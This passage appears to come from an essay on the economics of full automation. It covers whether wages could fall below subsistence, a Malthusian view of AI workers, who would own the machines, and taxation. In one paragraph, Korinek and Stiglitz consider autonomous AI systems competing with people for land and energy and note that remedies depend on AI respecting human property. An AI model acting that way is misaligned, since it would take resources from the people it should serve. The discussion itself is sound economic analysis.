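Scarce resources could therefore push wages back down to subsistence only if their share of income rose far above 5 percent, towards the roughly one half that went to land in pre-industrial England.

Technology could lower wages even with unlimited land. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which firms can put capital into robots or into equipment for human workers. Better robots draw capital away from that equipment, so people work with fewer tools. If equipment has a weight of one third in human production, making robots four times as efficient halves wages, unless technology also makes people more productive. To keep wages from falling, the technology that helps people has to improve at least half as fast as the robots. Restrepo's proof has a gap here, because workers who left the AI economy would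 face the same competition for tools.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* guesses that there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. For the near term, it emphasizes that AI workers could multiply much faster than railways or factories. If equipment stayed fixed and labour had a weight of two thirds in production, 8,000 times as many workers would cut wages to a twentieth of their original level. But the return on equipment would rise 400-fold, giving owners a strong reason to build more. A shortage of equipment could therefore reduce wages severely, but probably not permanently.

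The argument that wages will fall is stronger over the longer term. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Technical progress must therefore slow at some point, and scarce land and energy could then push wages down without productivity growth to offset the effect. Wages will probably fall in the distant future if the number of AI workers keeps growing, but this argument gives no reason to expect a fall within a century.

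Simulations can't determine wages after full automation either, because equations that fit today's economy equally well imply very different results. Korinek and Suh found that wages would rise and then stagnate at a low level, but Trammell objects that their answer depends on an arbitrary choice about which part of the equation to hold fixed.

Average pay could also be misleading during the change. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, show that pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise while total labour income shrinks. If 100 workers earning $50,000 became 10 workers earning $100,000, average pay would double but total pay would fall by 80 percent.

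### A Malthusian population of machines

Kremer's model of early population growth has almost the same form as a model of full automation, with people in place of machines.

| | Malthusian population | AI workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds workers | Parents | Owners of capital |
| Numbers grow when | Income exceeds subsistence | A copy earns more than it costs |
| Lowest lasting wage | What a person needs to live | What a machine costs to run and replace |
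| Who receives the surplus | Landowners | Owners of land and other scarce inputs |

Hanson expects copying to continue until a machine earns just enough for a tiny body, spare parts, a few watts of power and a network connection. If machines count as people, most people would then live at subsistence, and average income would fall back as Malthus predicted. Human incomes could still be high. Bryan Caplan reports in *What the Future Holds* that he and Hanson agree that humans would consume well above subsistence, while far more numerous machines earned only enough to subsist.

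People could fare better than peasants did when the population grew, because they can own the new workers. A peasant family with many children had more mouths to feed, and each child's labour competed with everyone else's. A family that owned AI workers would collect the workers' earnings and would build more only if doing so was profitable. People with property would resemble the landlords of the old economy, who stayed rich while wages were at subsistence.

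People with nothing but their labour could be worse off than they were in a Malthusian economy. In that economy, when wages fell below subsistence, deaths reduced the number of workers until wages recovered. Epoch AI points out that this lower limit on wages disappears if machines cost less to run than people need to live on. The machines would keep working at wages no person could survive on.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, consider what would happen if people did not own the AI systems. AI systems that acted for themselves would compete with people for land and energy, and would win because the cost of making and running them keeps falling while human needs hardly change. The human population could shrink without famine, because parents might decide they couldn't afford space and education for more children. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that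 people keep scarce resources they are not allowed to sell, or receive an income that rises with resource prices. Both remedies would depend on AI systems respecting human property.

### Who would own the machines

If property were the main source of income, small differences in ownership would lead to large differences in income. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year for 20 years, someone who kept a constant share of it would have 190 times as much income, while someone with no share would still get no income from it. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The richest 1 percent own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, and the poorer half own 1 percent. The poorer half have about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which would probably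 gain much less from automation than company shares.

Even a stable wage might buy less. Korinek and Stiglitz note that rich owners could outbid workers for housing in good locations. If a worker's pay stayed at $50,000 while rent rose from $15,000 to $40,000, the amount left for everything else would fall from $35,000 to $10,000. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) argues more generally that cheap production frees money for bidding on whatever remains scarce, so access to scarce goods depends partly on who owns them.

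Growth would not by itself force owners to share the gains with workers. At first, workers' savings help finance automation, so a collapse in wages could slow it. Edhan and Hellman use "breakaway" for the point at which savings from the income of capital and AI labour can pay for further automation. After that point, investment no longer depends on workers' savings.

Governments could tax owners and pay everyone an income. Trammell and Patel think this would be easier in one respect, because high taxes would no longer discourage people from doing work the economy needed. But capital could move abroad faster than it can today. If it earned 100 percent a year, an investor who sent all new investment to a low-tax country could have twice as much there as at home within a year.

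Land can't move, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. Trammell and Patel argue that such taxes could not contain inequality, because natural resources receive only about 5 percent of income. Raising living standards would take much less revenue than containing inequality. If output per person rose 100-fold and that share held, resource rents alone could pay everyone five times today's average output per person, even if wages had fallen to zero.
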